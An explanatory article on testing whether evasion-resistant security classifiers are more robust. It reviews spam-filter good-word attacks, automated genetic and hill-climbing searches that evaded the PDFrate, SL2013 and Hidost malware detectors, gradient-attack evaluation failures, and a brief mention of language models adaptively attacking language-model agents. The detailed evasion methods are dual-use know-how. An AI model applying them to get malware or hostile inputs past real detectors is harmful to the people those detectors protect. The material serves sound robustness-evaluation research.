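# Are evasion-resistant security classifiers more robust than ordinary ones, and how can the claim be tested?

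## What is an evasion-resistant classifier, and what could "more robust" mean?

A security classifier is a program, such as a spam filter or malware scanner, that sorts files, messages or network requests into malicious and benign. Many such programs learn the distinction from labelled examples. People who send spam and malware often keep altering their material until the classifier labels it benign, which researchers call evasion. A classifier is evasion-resistant if its makers designed or retrained it to withstand such alterations.

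A detector is a classifier that labels inputs as malicious or benign. A hardened detector has at least one built-in measure against evasion. An ordinary detector has none because its developers aimed only for accuracy on normal test data.

### From an input to a decision

A learned detector first converts its input, such as a file or an email, into a list of numbers called features. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, by Šrndić and Laskov, reports that PDFrate, an online service that rates how likely a PDF is to be malicious, computes 202 features, including the file's size, the number of fonts and the length of the author's name. A model then uses the features to compute a score. PDFrate's model consists of 1,000 decision trees, each a branching series of tests on the features, and the score is the share of trees that vote "malicious". The detector flags any input that scores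 above a threshold.

Spam filters of the type called naive Bayes have a simpler score, roughly:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over the words in the message, of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

Each word has a fixed weight. A word that occurs in 1% of legitimate emails and 0.1% of spam adds log 0.1, or about −2.3, to the message's score, which moves it towards benign.

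Raising a detector's threshold lowers the false positive rate, the share of benign inputs it wrongly flags, but lets more malicious inputs through. A mail provider that handles a million legitimate messages a day at a false positive rate of 1% blocks 10,000 of them, so providers have a strong reason to set the threshold high. A detector can become harder to evade just by flagging more inputs of every kind, and one that flags everything can't be evaded at all. Detectors should therefore be compared for resistance to evasion at the same false positive rate.

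### Evasion, and why a fixed test set tells little about it

An attack starts from a seed, a malicious sample that the detector catches. The attacker changes the seed to try to produce an evasive sample, one that the detector labels benign even though it still does its malicious work. An oracle checks whether the changed sample still does that work. For malware, the oracle is often a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs the file and records what happens. The attack budget limits what the attacker may use, including queries to the detector, computing time, changes to the sample and hours of human work. The evasion rate is the share of seeds for which a given attack finds an evasive sample within its budget.

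Developers usually report accuracy on test files that they kept out of training. That figure carries over to real use if future inputs resemble the test files, but attackers change the inputs by dropping what the detector catches and sending more of what it misses. A detector that misses one malicious file in a thousand may therefore do very well against files drawn at random and badly against someone who finds that one file and copies it. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) give another reason to expect such gaps. Malware in a training set differs from benign files in many ways that have nothing to do with causing harm, and a model learns these differences because they predict the labels well. An attacker can remove them without making the malware less harmful. Hidost, a PDF detector designed to resist evasion, had exceeded 99.9% accuracy on test data, yet Xu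 and colleagues' automated search found an evasive version of each of the 500 malicious files it started from.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on whether it is tested in feature space, the space of the numbers that a detector computes, or in problem space, the space of actual files and messages. Changing the numbers is easy, but there may be no file that has the new ones. Šrndić and Laskov repeated a test by PDFrate's developers, who had simulated an attack by overwriting the most informative features with values typical of benign documents. The attack severely reduced accuracy in feature space but was ineffective when built into real PDFs, because changing one feature of a file also changes others. Another of Šrndić and Laskov's attacks produced feature values that no real file could have, with a negative file size and an author field of length zero that contained eleven characters.

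Yet their own attacks still worked after losing precision in the same translation, so the loss varies and a tester has to build the files to measure it. A realizable attack is one whose result is a working malicious sample or could become one.

### Good words in spam

The problem is older than machine-learned malware detection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to a theoretical paper from 1988 and then to work on spam filters from around 2004. The best-known measurements from that period are in Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). Spammers had begun to pad their messages with words typical of legitimate mail, and the paper measured how many such words it takes to get a message past a filter.

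They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter's weights are set to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Both had a false positive rate of 10%, partly because users had mislabelled some messages. They measured how many words had to be added to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

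| What the attacker could do | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess, with no access to the filter | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Test messages, moderate effort | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Test messages, large effort | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Guessing worked only if the attacker chose the right kind of words. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them, and the most frequent English words had so little effect that an attacker would have needed about 850 to 2,100 of them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) likewise reported that random or common words had failed against naive Bayes. That is correct for those words, but the figures in the table's top row come from a better guess, words that are frequent in ordinary text and rare in spam.

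The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes by the usual standard, missing 31% less spam at the same false positive rate. But it was easier to evade. An attacker with enough queries could defeat it with nine words, compared with 29 for naive Bayes. Its accuracy came with some very large weights, and spammers can exploit words with large negative weights. Lowd and Meek then trained a version with smaller weights, an early hardened detector. Attacks on it took 60% to 100% more words and also more queries, though no more than three times as many. It was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

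### What the attacker knows

The spammer in these experiments learned only whether each query was blocked. Vassilev and colleagues call such an attack decision-based. It is one of two kinds of black-box attack, in which the attacker can submit inputs but knows little or nothing about how the system works. In the other kind, a score-based attack, the detector also returns its score, so the attacker can tell whether a change helped even when the sample remains blocked. PDFrate gave its users a percentage, and Šrndić and Laskov remark that this reveals far more than anyone needs for a decision.

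The taxonomy uses the term gray-box for the range between black-box access and full knowledge. A gray-box attacker may know the type of model but not its parameters, or may know which features the detector computes. The taxonomy describes knowledge of the features as important in cybersecurity, where a separate step extracts them before any learning. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model. Few real attackers know this much, but testers assume it to measure the worst case. The white-box definition includes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the specific defence in place.

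Against PDFrate, knowing the training data and the type of model helps an attacker surprisingly little beyond knowing some of the features. Šrndić and Laskov took 100 malicious PDFs, nearly all of which had a score of 100%. Knowing only part of the feature set, and making no queries during the attack, they lowered the median score to about 33%. When they also had the training data and knew the type of model, they lowered it to about 28%. An attacker who lacks the real model can train a substitute on similar data and attack that, and the resulting evasions often work on the real model too. PDFrate is one research system with published features and no periodic retraining, so the figures will not hold everywhere, but they are evidence against relying on secrecy about the model alone.

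Many attackers use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which required no knowledge of the model.

### Three ways to harden a detector

Developers can retrain a detector on correctly labeled samples that evade it, a method called adversarial training. They can also constrain the form of the model so that certain manipulations cannot help an attacker evade it. For example, a monotone detector's malice score never falls when an attacker adds features. Or they can seek a proof, called a certificate, that no input in a stated set of variations changes the detector's decision.

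Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean data and takes a lot of computation, and that the methods that produce certificates either reduce accuracy too or scale poorly to large models.

### Four meanings of "more robust"

When a paper or a vendor calls a hardened detector more robust than an ordinary one, this could mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

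The most common meaning of "more robust" is a lower evasion rate at a fixed budget. The tester runs the same attack with the same budget against both detectors and counts how often it succeeds. If it succeeds on 80 of 100 seeds against the ordinary detector and 20 against the hardened one, the hardened one is more robust in this sense. The result is specific to that attack and budget, and a larger budget or a cleverer attack may close the gap.

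A different claim is that each evasion takes more effort. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* measures the effort of making an evasive sample by adding up the changes to the seed, each multiplied by a factor set for that feature. It also drops earlier work's assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, so learning about the filter adds to the effort. The spam filter with smaller weights was more robust in this sense. Whether the extra effort matters depends on what the attacker stands to gain. In their spam study, Lowd and Meek judged that sending 100,000 test emails is reasonable for a word list that gets 10 million messages through, but that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Making evasion harder can be worthwhile even without a proof. Vassilev and colleagues make this case for adversarial testing, which can close off enough routes that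 an attack takes more effort or skill than many would-be attackers have.

"More robust" could also mean better able to resist attacks that were not used in training. A retrained detector may have learned to recognise one attack and little else. In a preliminary experiment, Lowd and Meek found that padding spam with good words cut the amount blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by over 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on padded messages, both filters blocked about as much spam under attack as they had originally blocked without one. The recovery is impressive, but the filters had just trained on the same kind of attack. Lowd and Meek assumed, and said they hoped, that filters could retrain faster than spammers could find new good words.

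The strongest claim is that no evasive sample exists in a stated set, such as all messages made by adding two words to a seed message. If this is true, no attack that stays within the set can succeed, regardless of its budget or whether anyone has thought of it yet. The claim is also the narrowest, because it does not cover messages with a third added word.

A hypothetical case shows how much these claims can differ. Suppose an attacker may add any two words from a list of 1,000 to a blocked message, which gives 499,500 possible pairs. An ordinary filter lets the message through if either word is one of ten on the list, while a hardened filter lets it through only for one particular pair, which works on every message. A tester tries up to 1,000 random pairs on each of 500 blocked messages and sees only the filter's decisions.

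About one pair in fifty defeats the ordinary filter, so nearly every search succeeds and the evasion rate is close to 100%. Each search against the hardened filter has about one chance in 500 of succeeding, so the tester should expect a single evasion, a rate of 0.2%. The hardened filter is much more robust if that means fewer evasions at a fixed budget, but not if it means that no evasive sample exists in the set, because all 500 messages have one. The test used 500,000 queries in total, slightly more than there are pairs. An attacker who used the same number to try each pair once would be certain to find the one that works and could then add it to every message.

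## What happened when an automated search attacked a detector built to resist evasion?

In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (2013), Šrndić and Laskov reported that a strong attack barely affected their PDF detector. They disguised 5,000 malicious test files by giving each one all the features of the benign document that the detector rated most confidently as benign. The detector missed 28 of the files without the disguise and 30 with it. They considered this disguise the strongest imitation attack conceivable, and they had no rigorous explanation for why it had so little effect.

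Xu and colleagues attacked the same detector in 2016 and called it Hidost. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning and Security of Non-Executable Files*, Šrndić (2017) calls the 2013 detector SL2013 and uses the name Hidost only for a later redesign. The distinction matters because other researchers have since run the same attack on both and got different results.

### What SL2013 measures, and why it seemed safe

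A PDF file consists of objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts, that refer to one another and form a tree. SL2013 ignores most of what the objects contain and checks which paths through the tree exist, such as the path from the document's root to its list of pages. Each feature is 1 if the file has a particular path and 0 if it doesn't. Šrndić and Laskov used the 6,087 paths that occurred in at least 1,000 of the 658,763 files they had collected. They did not select the paths that best separated malware from benign files, because they thought doing so would make it easy for an attacker to add features typical of benign files.

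The model is a support vector machine (SVM), which places a boundary between the malicious and benign training examples with as wide a margin as possible. A file's score is its distance from the boundary, positive on the malicious side and negative on the benign side. In a linear SVM the boundary is flat and each path has a fixed weight, like a word in a naive Bayes spam filter, so an attacker can add the paths with the most negative weights. SL2013 uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which lets the boundary curve. The effect of adding a path then depends on which other paths the file has, so it is harder to work out what to add. The disguise that seemed to fail against SL2013 cut a linear SVM's accuracy to about 50%.

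Šrndić and Laskov assumed that an attacker could add content to a malicious file but not remove any, since removing content might break the exploit. They acknowledged that they couldn't verify this. They also applied the disguise only in feature space and did not build the disguised PDFs.

The figure of 30 missed files came from a programming error. When Šrndić later tried to reproduce the experiment, he found that the code had copied the features of the most benign-looking file in the malicious set, so it had disguised malware as other malware. After he corrected the code, accuracy fell to 50%. The original test used equal numbers of malicious and benign files, so if the corrected figure covers both, almost every disguised file evaded detection. Šrndić now counts the experiment as evidence against SL2013's robustness, and he believes other researchers would soon have found the error if he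 had released the code.

This correction came out after Xu and colleagues had run their attack. They describe SL2013 as designed to resist evasion, which is fair only in a weak sense. The detector's developers chose features and a model they thought would be hard to evade, but did not retrain it on evasive samples or prove anything about it. The 2013 paper is mostly about accuracy and speed, and presents the detector's resistance as a surprise.

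### How the search works

Xu and colleagues also attacked PDFrate, the ordinary detector in this comparison. Smutz and Stavrou introduced it in *Malicious PDF Detection Using Metadata and Structural Features* (2012), which reported classification rates well above 99%. Xu and colleagues attacked a copy called Mimicus, which Šrndić and Laskov had built from the 135 publicly documented PDFrate features. Mimicus labels a file malicious when more than half of its decision trees do.

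In this score-based attack, the attacker does not know the model but has a rough idea of the features, enough to decide that the search should alter the tree of objects. The search program, EvadeML, uses genetic programming, a method that imitates natural selection. For each seed it works as follows:

1. It creates a population of 48 variants by changing copies of the seed at random. Each object in a file has a 10% chance of mutation, in which the program deletes the object, replaces it or inserts another one after it. The new objects come from three benign PDFs.
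2. A sandbox serves as the oracle and tests each variant.
3. The detector scores each variant, and the program converts the score into a measure of fitness. Variants that no longer work get the lowest possible fitness.
4. The program keeps the fittest variants. It replaces broken ones with the original seed, the best variant so far or the best variant of the previous generation.
5. It mutates the survivors and repeats the process until it finds an evasive sample or reaches 20 generations.

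For variants that still work, the fitness is:

fitness against PDFrate = 0.5 − score

fitness against SL2013 = −(distance from the boundary)

A positive fitness value means that the detector labels a working malicious file benign. One seed had a PDFrate score of 0.998 and therefore a fitness of −0.498. After the program inserted some ordinary pages, the score fell to 0.43 and the fitness rose to 0.07, so the search succeeded. The search needs to see the detector's scores, and Xu and colleagues accept that hiding them might make their method infeasible.

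When a search succeeds, the program also stores the sequence of changes and tries it on other seeds. If the search fails, it stores the sequence that came closest instead. Reusing sequences saves a lot of work if the seeds are similar.

The oracle took the most computing time. Xu and colleagues used Cuckoo, a sandbox that opened each file in an old version of Adobe's PDF reader on a virtual Windows machine. They recorded which web addresses and hosts each seed tried to contact and required its variants to do the same. They had also tried an oracle that looked for malicious code without checking that it ran in a real reader. That oracle accepted many variants that would not have worked, because random changes often leave the malicious code in the file but stop it from running.

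Even Cuckoo was not fully consistent. Over ten runs of each seed, the most common network behaviour appeared 95% of the time on average, but only half the time for the least consistent seed. These errors mostly make the attack look less successful than it was, because a working variant may fail to show its behaviour, while a broken one is unlikely to contact the right hosts by accident.

### What the search found

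The search found working evasive versions of all 500 seeds against both detectors. On one desktop computer, it took just under six days for PDFrate, or about 16 minutes per seed, and about two days for SL2013, or 5 minutes per seed. More than 90% of that time went to the sandbox, which could test 1,000 files an hour, so the search needed roughly 240 sandbox runs per seed against PDFrate and 80 against SL2013. If "more robust" means that each evasion takes more effort, SL2013, the detector built to resist evasion, was less robust than PDFrate, the ordinary one.

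The limit of 20 generations understates the attack budget, because Xu and colleagues reran failed searches using changes stored from earlier rounds. They needed four rounds to evade PDFrate on every seed and two for SL2013. The 100% evasion rate is therefore the combined result of all the rounds, and a single 20-generation search without stored changes would have had a lower rate.

PDFrate was vulnerable because it relied on features that reflected the habits of malware authors. In the example above, the seed contained no fonts because an exploit needs no visible text, while nearly all benign documents have some. The inserted pages raised the font count from 0 to 70, which affected the score more than any other change. For 155 seeds, inserting one page object was enough to evade detection, but the last 100 took sequences of 48 to 354 changes.

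SL2013's seeds varied less in difficulty. One sequence of 61 changes worked on 334 of them. The longest sequence had 85 changes but altered only 23 of SL2013's features, so a more careful attacker could have left out many of the changes.

The search also directly tested the 2013 claim, which concerned attackers who only add content. Of the 2,859 files it found that evaded SL2013, 761 had only gained features, 21 had only lost features, and 2,077 had done both. More than a quarter therefore used the kind of attack that SL2013 had seemed to withstand. The other files show that Šrndić and Laskov were also wrong to rule out deletion, because an attacker can remove parts of a malicious PDF as long as a sandbox is available to reject the versions that no longer work.

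### The one sign of greater resistance

Xu and colleagues then gave each detector the files that had evaded the other. Files made to evade SL2013 also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 seeds (77.6%), while files made to evade PDFrate also evaded SL2013 for only two seeds.

The difference comes from the features each detector uses. To evade SL2013, the search has to change which paths exist in the file. Adding or removing objects also changes the file's size and the counts and positions of its objects, which PDFrate measures. But changes in size and counts can evade PDFrate while leaving most of SL2013's paths intact.

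The transfer result is the only one in the original experiment that favours SL2013. The evasion rates were equal, and the search took a third as long against SL2013. In that shorter run it produced far fewer evasive files per seed, 5.7 compared with 34, but an attacker needs only one. The transfer result would matter if an attacker could query PDFrate but had no access to SL2013 or anything like it, because almost none of the files from the PDFrate search would have evaded SL2013. An attacker who knows that the target uses structural paths could train a substitute on those features and attack that, so the advantage depends on the attacker practising on a detector that is unlike the target.

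### Doubts about the seeds and the features

The 500 seeds came from Contagio, an archive of 10,980 malicious PDFs. Xu and colleagues excluded most of the files because they showed no network activity in the sandbox, which left 1,384 unique files that the program could take apart and rebuild. PDFrate detected 1,378 of these, while SL2013 detected only 502. The researchers kept the 500 that both detected.

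SL2013, as run in this experiment, missed 882 of the 1,384 malicious files (64%) before any changes were made to evade it, and its evasion rate excludes these misses. PDFrate had an advantage because its training data included 5,000 malicious files from the same archive, probably including many of the seeds. But that does not explain why SL2013 did so badly. In the 2013 tests, it caught 95% of malicious files that were about two months newer than its training data.

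Šrndić suspected that the model had received the wrong features. For the redesigned Hidost, he had merged PDF paths that mean the same thing, such as paths that differ only in the name an author gave to a font. He believed that Xu and colleagues had extracted these merged paths and given them to the 2013 model, which was trained on unmerged ones. Many of the model's 6,087 features would then be marked absent in every file, even in files that contained the corresponding paths.

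Šrndić also objected that the seeds had too little variety. They exploited only two vulnerabilities (333 seeds used one and 167 the other) in a single version of the PDF reader. One sequence of changes worked on 334 seeds, which supports his objection because it suggests that many were closely related. Xu and colleagues had argued that discarding files does no harm as long as the selection is not biased, and that many were lost only because of their choice of sandbox. That argument is reasonable for estimating how well the attack works on files like these, but it gives less reason to expect the same success rate on malware that uses other exploits. Šrndić considered the results plausible but probably too favourable to the attack.

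### The rerun

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) found a bug in EvadeML's feature extraction that made it evaluate files on the wrong features, which may well be the mismatch Šrndić suspected. They then ran the corrected attack, with the same population size, mutation rate and limit on generations, on 100 of the original seeds that they had kept out of training.

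They tested four detectors before hardening them by retraining. Two were SL2013 and the redesigned Hidost. The other two used PDFrate's 135 features with an RBF SVM in place of the decision trees. One kept the features as ordinary numbers, and the other made them binary by changing every nonzero value to 1.

| Detector | Features | Evasion rate, original run (500 seeds) | Evasion rate, rerun (100 seeds) |
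|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, ordinary numbers | 135 | 100% (decision trees) | 98% (SVM) |
| PDFrate, binary | 135 | not tested | 0% |
| SL2013 | 6,087 | 100% (with the bug) | 84% |
| Hidost (redesign) | 961 | not tested | 98% |

SL2013 thus resisted the attack on 16 of the 100 seeds, while the original run had suggested it would resist on none. Tong and colleagues attributed the difference to the bug. But they also trained their own copy of SL2013 on files from Contagio, while Xu and colleagues used the developers' model, so some of the difference could come from the training data.

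In the rerun, SL2013 did slightly better than PDFrate with ordinary numbers, resisting evasion on 16 seeds rather than two. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance if the seeds are independent, but this is less certain if some are near-copies of each other. The automated search still evaded SL2013 on 84% of seeds, far from the near-immunity that the 2013 paper reported.

The bug also casts doubt on other findings about SL2013 from the original run, including the 761 evasive files that only added features and the transfer to and from PDFrate. The conclusion about adding features does not depend on those files, because Šrndić's corrected disguise also only added features and cut SL2013's accuracy to 50%, although that test took place in feature space. No second source supports the transfer result, so it is weaker evidence for SL2013 than the gap between 2 and 388 suggests.

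The redesign did not help against this attack. Šrndić had merged equivalent paths partly to stop attackers from hiding malicious content under an unusual path that SL2013 would not check. He reported that Hidost was much less vulnerable to this trick, which may be true, but Tong and colleagues' search evaded Hidost more often than it evaded SL2013. They tested Hidost's merged paths as binary features with an SVM. The version in Šrndić's thesis used numerical features and a random forest, the same type of model as PDFrate's, so we can't be sure from the 98% how that version would have done.

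### What a failed search would have shown

The binary version of PDFrate performed best in the rerun, although nobody had designed it to resist evasion. The search failed against it on all 100 seeds. Tong and colleagues called this one of their great surprises, because the version that used the same features as ordinary numbers had offered almost no protection. The binary version did worse against other attacks in the same study, including one that imitated the benign documents it rated least malicious, so a tester who had run only the search might have wrongly concluded that it was immune.

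The search method can also limit how often an attack succeeds. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes EvadeHC, a hill-climbing search that succeeded much more often than EvadeML when the testers lowered a detector's threshold and capped the number of queries.

Before either result appeared, Xu and colleagues had warned against reading too much into a failed search. They chose their search settings without tuning them, and they noted that when such a search finds nothing, there may be no evasive sample or the search may need more computing time. A skilled attacker can also make changes that random mutation would never produce. They wrote that if their search had failed against a detector, this would "certainly" not have justified confidence that other methods, including manual work, would fail too.

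## Why can an attack fail when evasive samples exist?

A search can miss evasive files that exist, and Dang, Huang and Chang documented many such misses in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*. They ran three searches on the 500 seeds from Xu and colleagues' study. All three inserted, deleted and replaced objects in the PDFs, and each could query the detector about 2,500 times per seed. The first made its changes at random. The second was Xu and colleagues' genetic search, without its store of changes that had worked on other seeds. The third was EvadeHC, which receives only an accept or reject decision from the detector.

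Dang and colleagues made evasion harder by lowering the detectors' thresholds, so that a file needed a more benign score to pass. PDFrate's threshold is normally 0.5 and Hidost's is 0. (Hidost here appears to be SL2013.)

| Detector and threshold | Random search | Genetic search | EvadeHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, 0.45 | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| PDFrate, 0.35 | 5% | 26% | 35% |
| Hidost, −0.75 | 8% | 50% | 62% |

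A tester using only the random search would have reported a 5% evasion rate for PDFrate at a threshold of 0.35. EvadeHC evaded the same detector on about 175 of the 500 seeds (35%), so the random search missed evasive files for at least 150 seeds. The true number of missed seeds may be higher, since 35% is only what the best of three searches found.

The lower threshold probably did remove some evasive files, because a file that scores 0.4 gets past a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.35. It also made the remaining ones harder to find, and nobody can separate the two effects from evasion rates alone. PDFrate's developers had reported that moving the threshold anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 hardly changed its accuracy on ordinary files, so lowering it within that range seems to do little harm to accuracy. How well it protects against evasion depends on how many evasive files are left.

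### Too little searching, or the wrong changes

An attack can fail because it runs out of time or queries before it finds an evasive sample. At normal thresholds and with no cap on queries, the random search also evaded both detectors on all 500 seeds. It needed about 1,050 random sequences of changes per evasion against PDFrate and 1,550 against Hidost. Against Hidost, a version of the search that tested every intermediate file took an average of 6.7 hours per evasion. A version that skipped most of the tests took 40 minutes, and EvadeHC took five minutes. A tester who allowed one hour per seed could have reached opposite conclusions with the two random versions, even though both make their changes in the same way.

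Dang and colleagues found that Hidost often took more effort to evade than PDFrate, which reverses an earlier ranking. Xu and colleagues' search had taken a third as long against SL2013 as against PDFrate. One reason for the difference may be that Xu and colleagues reused sequences that had worked on other seeds. Which detector takes more effort to evade can therefore depend on the search.

The attacker's budget also matters in attacks on language-model agents, programs in which a language model reads outside material and acts on it. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had one language model attack another and change its approach after each reply. The attacker succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests when only the first round counted and in 7.9% to 16.8% when it had 15 rounds.

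More searching doesn't help if the attack can't make the change needed to evade the detector. Suppose a detector flags every PDF that contains a certain object. An attacker who only inserts content will never evade it, even if deleting the object would leave the exploit working. One remedy is to combine attackers that make different kinds of changes. Jain and colleagues combined three language models and found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many successful inputs as the best model found alone. The three together also had three times as many attempts, so some of the gain must come from the extra attempts.

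### Bad feedback

If the sandbox misses the malicious behaviour of an evasive file that still works, the search discards that file. On average, a seed failed to show its usual behaviour in about 5% of Xu and colleagues' sandbox runs. Such errors matter more when a search relies on several tests in a row. The faster random search applies 50 to 80 changes to a seed, then uses a binary search to look for the point at which the file stopped working. This takes about six tests, each of which halves the range that must contain the break. If each test of a working file has a 5% chance of a wrong answer, up to about a quarter of the sequences will contain an error (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%). The search then places the break too early and may miss an evasive version. Dang and colleagues, whose EvadeHC also uses a binary search, assumed that the sandbox always gives the same answer for the same file.

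A search that improves files step by step also needs a way to rank those that have not yet succeeded. The genetic search prefers the working files with the most benign scores, even if the next change is likely to break them. EvadeHC ranks by counting changes. Along each random sequence it compares two numbers:

m = the number of changes after which the file stops working

r = the number of changes after which the detector accepts the file

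EvadeHC applies a sequence of random changes to a malicious file and finds m, the step at which the exploit breaks, and r, the step at which the detector accepts the file. If r is smaller than m, the file at step r is evasive and the search ends. Otherwise, EvadeHC scores each sequence by m − r, keeps the best five of 20, and starts new sequences from the file three-quarters of the way to each one's breaking point. For one seed file attacked with Hidost as the detector, m was 42 and r was 60, so a typical random sequence destroyed the exploit well before the detector accepted the file. EvadeHC gradually closes that gap by building on the sequences where it is smallest.

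EvadeHC beat the genetic search without seeing the detector's scores. Dang and colleagues suspect this is because its ranking uses information from both the sandbox and the detector. They also point out that if attackers can evade a detector, its score can't be a reliable measure of how malicious a file is.

EvadeHC's ranking can also become useless. Dang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which each change either destroys the file's malicious function completely or leaves it intact, and either gets the file past the detector or has no effect on detection. All files that still work and are still blocked are then equally likely to lead to an evasive one, so ranking them doesn't help and EvadeHC does no better than random search.

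An attacker who has the model can often compute a gradient, which shows how fast the score changes with each feature. The attack then alters the features in the direction that lowers the score fastest. This usually takes far fewer attempts than random search, but a defence can make the gradient unreliable without removing any evasive inputs.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. The attacker makes small changes to an image's pixels, and researchers report accuracy under attack, the share of images that the classifier still gets right. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated the original evaluations of several published defences on 100 images each. Defensive distillation, which trains a model to give extreme outputs, left the attack with no usable gradient, and accuracy was 95%. It fell to 1% when the attack used the values from just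 before the model's final step. Another defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, so the model's score changes abruptly and the gradient is mostly noise. Accuracy fell from 67% to 9% after the researchers averaged the gradient over many nearby points, ran the attack for longer and fixed a bug.

### Attacks that ignore the defence

An attack may also fail because nobody adapted it to the defence. One defence compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Compression has no usable gradient, so the defence's developers attacked the classifier without the compression step and then tried the resulting images on the full system. In Pintor and colleagues' version of this test, accuracy was 74%, but it fell to about 1% when the attack included an approximation of the compression.

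Researchers have made mistakes like these repeatedly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several published image defences whose evaluations had failed because of spoiled gradients. Other researchers then wrote guidelines for better evaluations, but Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). According to Pintor and colleagues, all 13 had appeared after the guidelines. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences later shown to be ineffective. Malware detectors may not fail at the same rate, because a malware author has to keep a program working while someone attacking an image can alter any pixel, but malware testers can easily make the same mistakes.

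### Planting something for the attack to find

Researchers can check an attack by running it where they know it can succeed. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues built such a test for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They plant adversarial examples, the image counterpart of evasive samples. Each is an altered image that changes the classifier's decision while staying within a permitted distance of the original.

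The test treats a neural network as two parts. The feature extractor f turns the image into a list of numbers, and the last layer turns those numbers into a decision. The tester leaves f alone and replaces the last layer. For each test image x:

1. Draw random altered images that lie well inside the permitted distance from x, and label them 0, together with x itself.
2. Draw one or more altered images at exactly the permitted distance, and label them 1.
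3. Compute f for all these images and train a new last layer, g, that separates the two groups without error.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, h(x) = g(f(x)), and record whether it finds an image that h labels 1.

The images from step 2 are within the permitted distance and h labels them differently from x, so at least one adversarial example exists. If the attack finds none, the attack is flawed. The test uses the same f as the real defence, so anything in f that obstructs the attack on the real defence is likely to obstruct it in the test too. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the test images.

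The test can be too easy, so Zimmermann and colleagues also sample random images within the permitted distance, about as many as the attack uses. If random sampling does nearly as well as the attack, passing the test is weak evidence that the attack is effective. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then checking that random sampling still does much worse.

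They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. The test led to errors in the evaluations of the other two, which had not yet been broken. In one of these, the original attack found a planted example for only 4% of images. The code had not frozen some layers of the network, so their behaviour changed during the attack. Freezing them and increasing the attack from 20 steps to 75 gave it a perfect score on the test and cut the defence's accuracy from 60% to about 1%.

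The other defence is closer to a malware detector, because it has a separate component that rejects suspicious inputs. A weak attack might ignore that component and still pass the test, so Zimmermann and colleagues run the test twice, first with planted examples that the component accepts and then with planted examples that it rejects. In the second run, the attack has to find an input that gets rejected. The original attack targeted only the classifier and scored 26% and 63%. A new attack that accounted for both parts scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

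The test also passed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack worked but was set to move each image away from the classifier's prediction instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's errors. The modified classifier makes no errors on the original images, so the bug had no effect in the test. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test harder. Four later attacks failed the test even though they had broken their target defences. Failing the test therefore means that an attack is too weak to support a claim of robustness, but passing does not show that it is strong enough.

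For malware, the planted sample would have to be a working file that the attack's permitted changes can produce. Otherwise a good search could fail the test because no such file exists.

### Warning signs while an attack runs

Pintor and colleagues look for faults in the record of an attack's progress. They list six ways a gradient attack can go wrong, each with a check that a program can run. The loss in the table is the quantity the attack is designed to reduce.

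| What went wrong | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the computation fails | Approximate the part that causes this |
| Noisy gradient | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over many nearby inputs |
| Discarded success | An earlier step succeeded, but the attack returned a later one that had failed | Return the best result |
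| Stopped too early | The last ten steps still account for 1% or more of all progress | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Attack not adapted | The result defeats a substitute model but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Search is stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the changes | Change the loss |

The last check works because, with no limit on how much the image can change, an attacker can replace it with an image of something else, so success is always possible. Discarding successful samples is a programming error, which Pintor and colleagues found in the standard gradient attack of four widely used Python libraries.

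At least one warning appeared for each of seven image defences. Accuracy was 32–95% under the original attacks and 0–9% under the repaired ones. Attacks on two controls, an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one, set off no warnings and left accuracy at 0% and 48% respectively.

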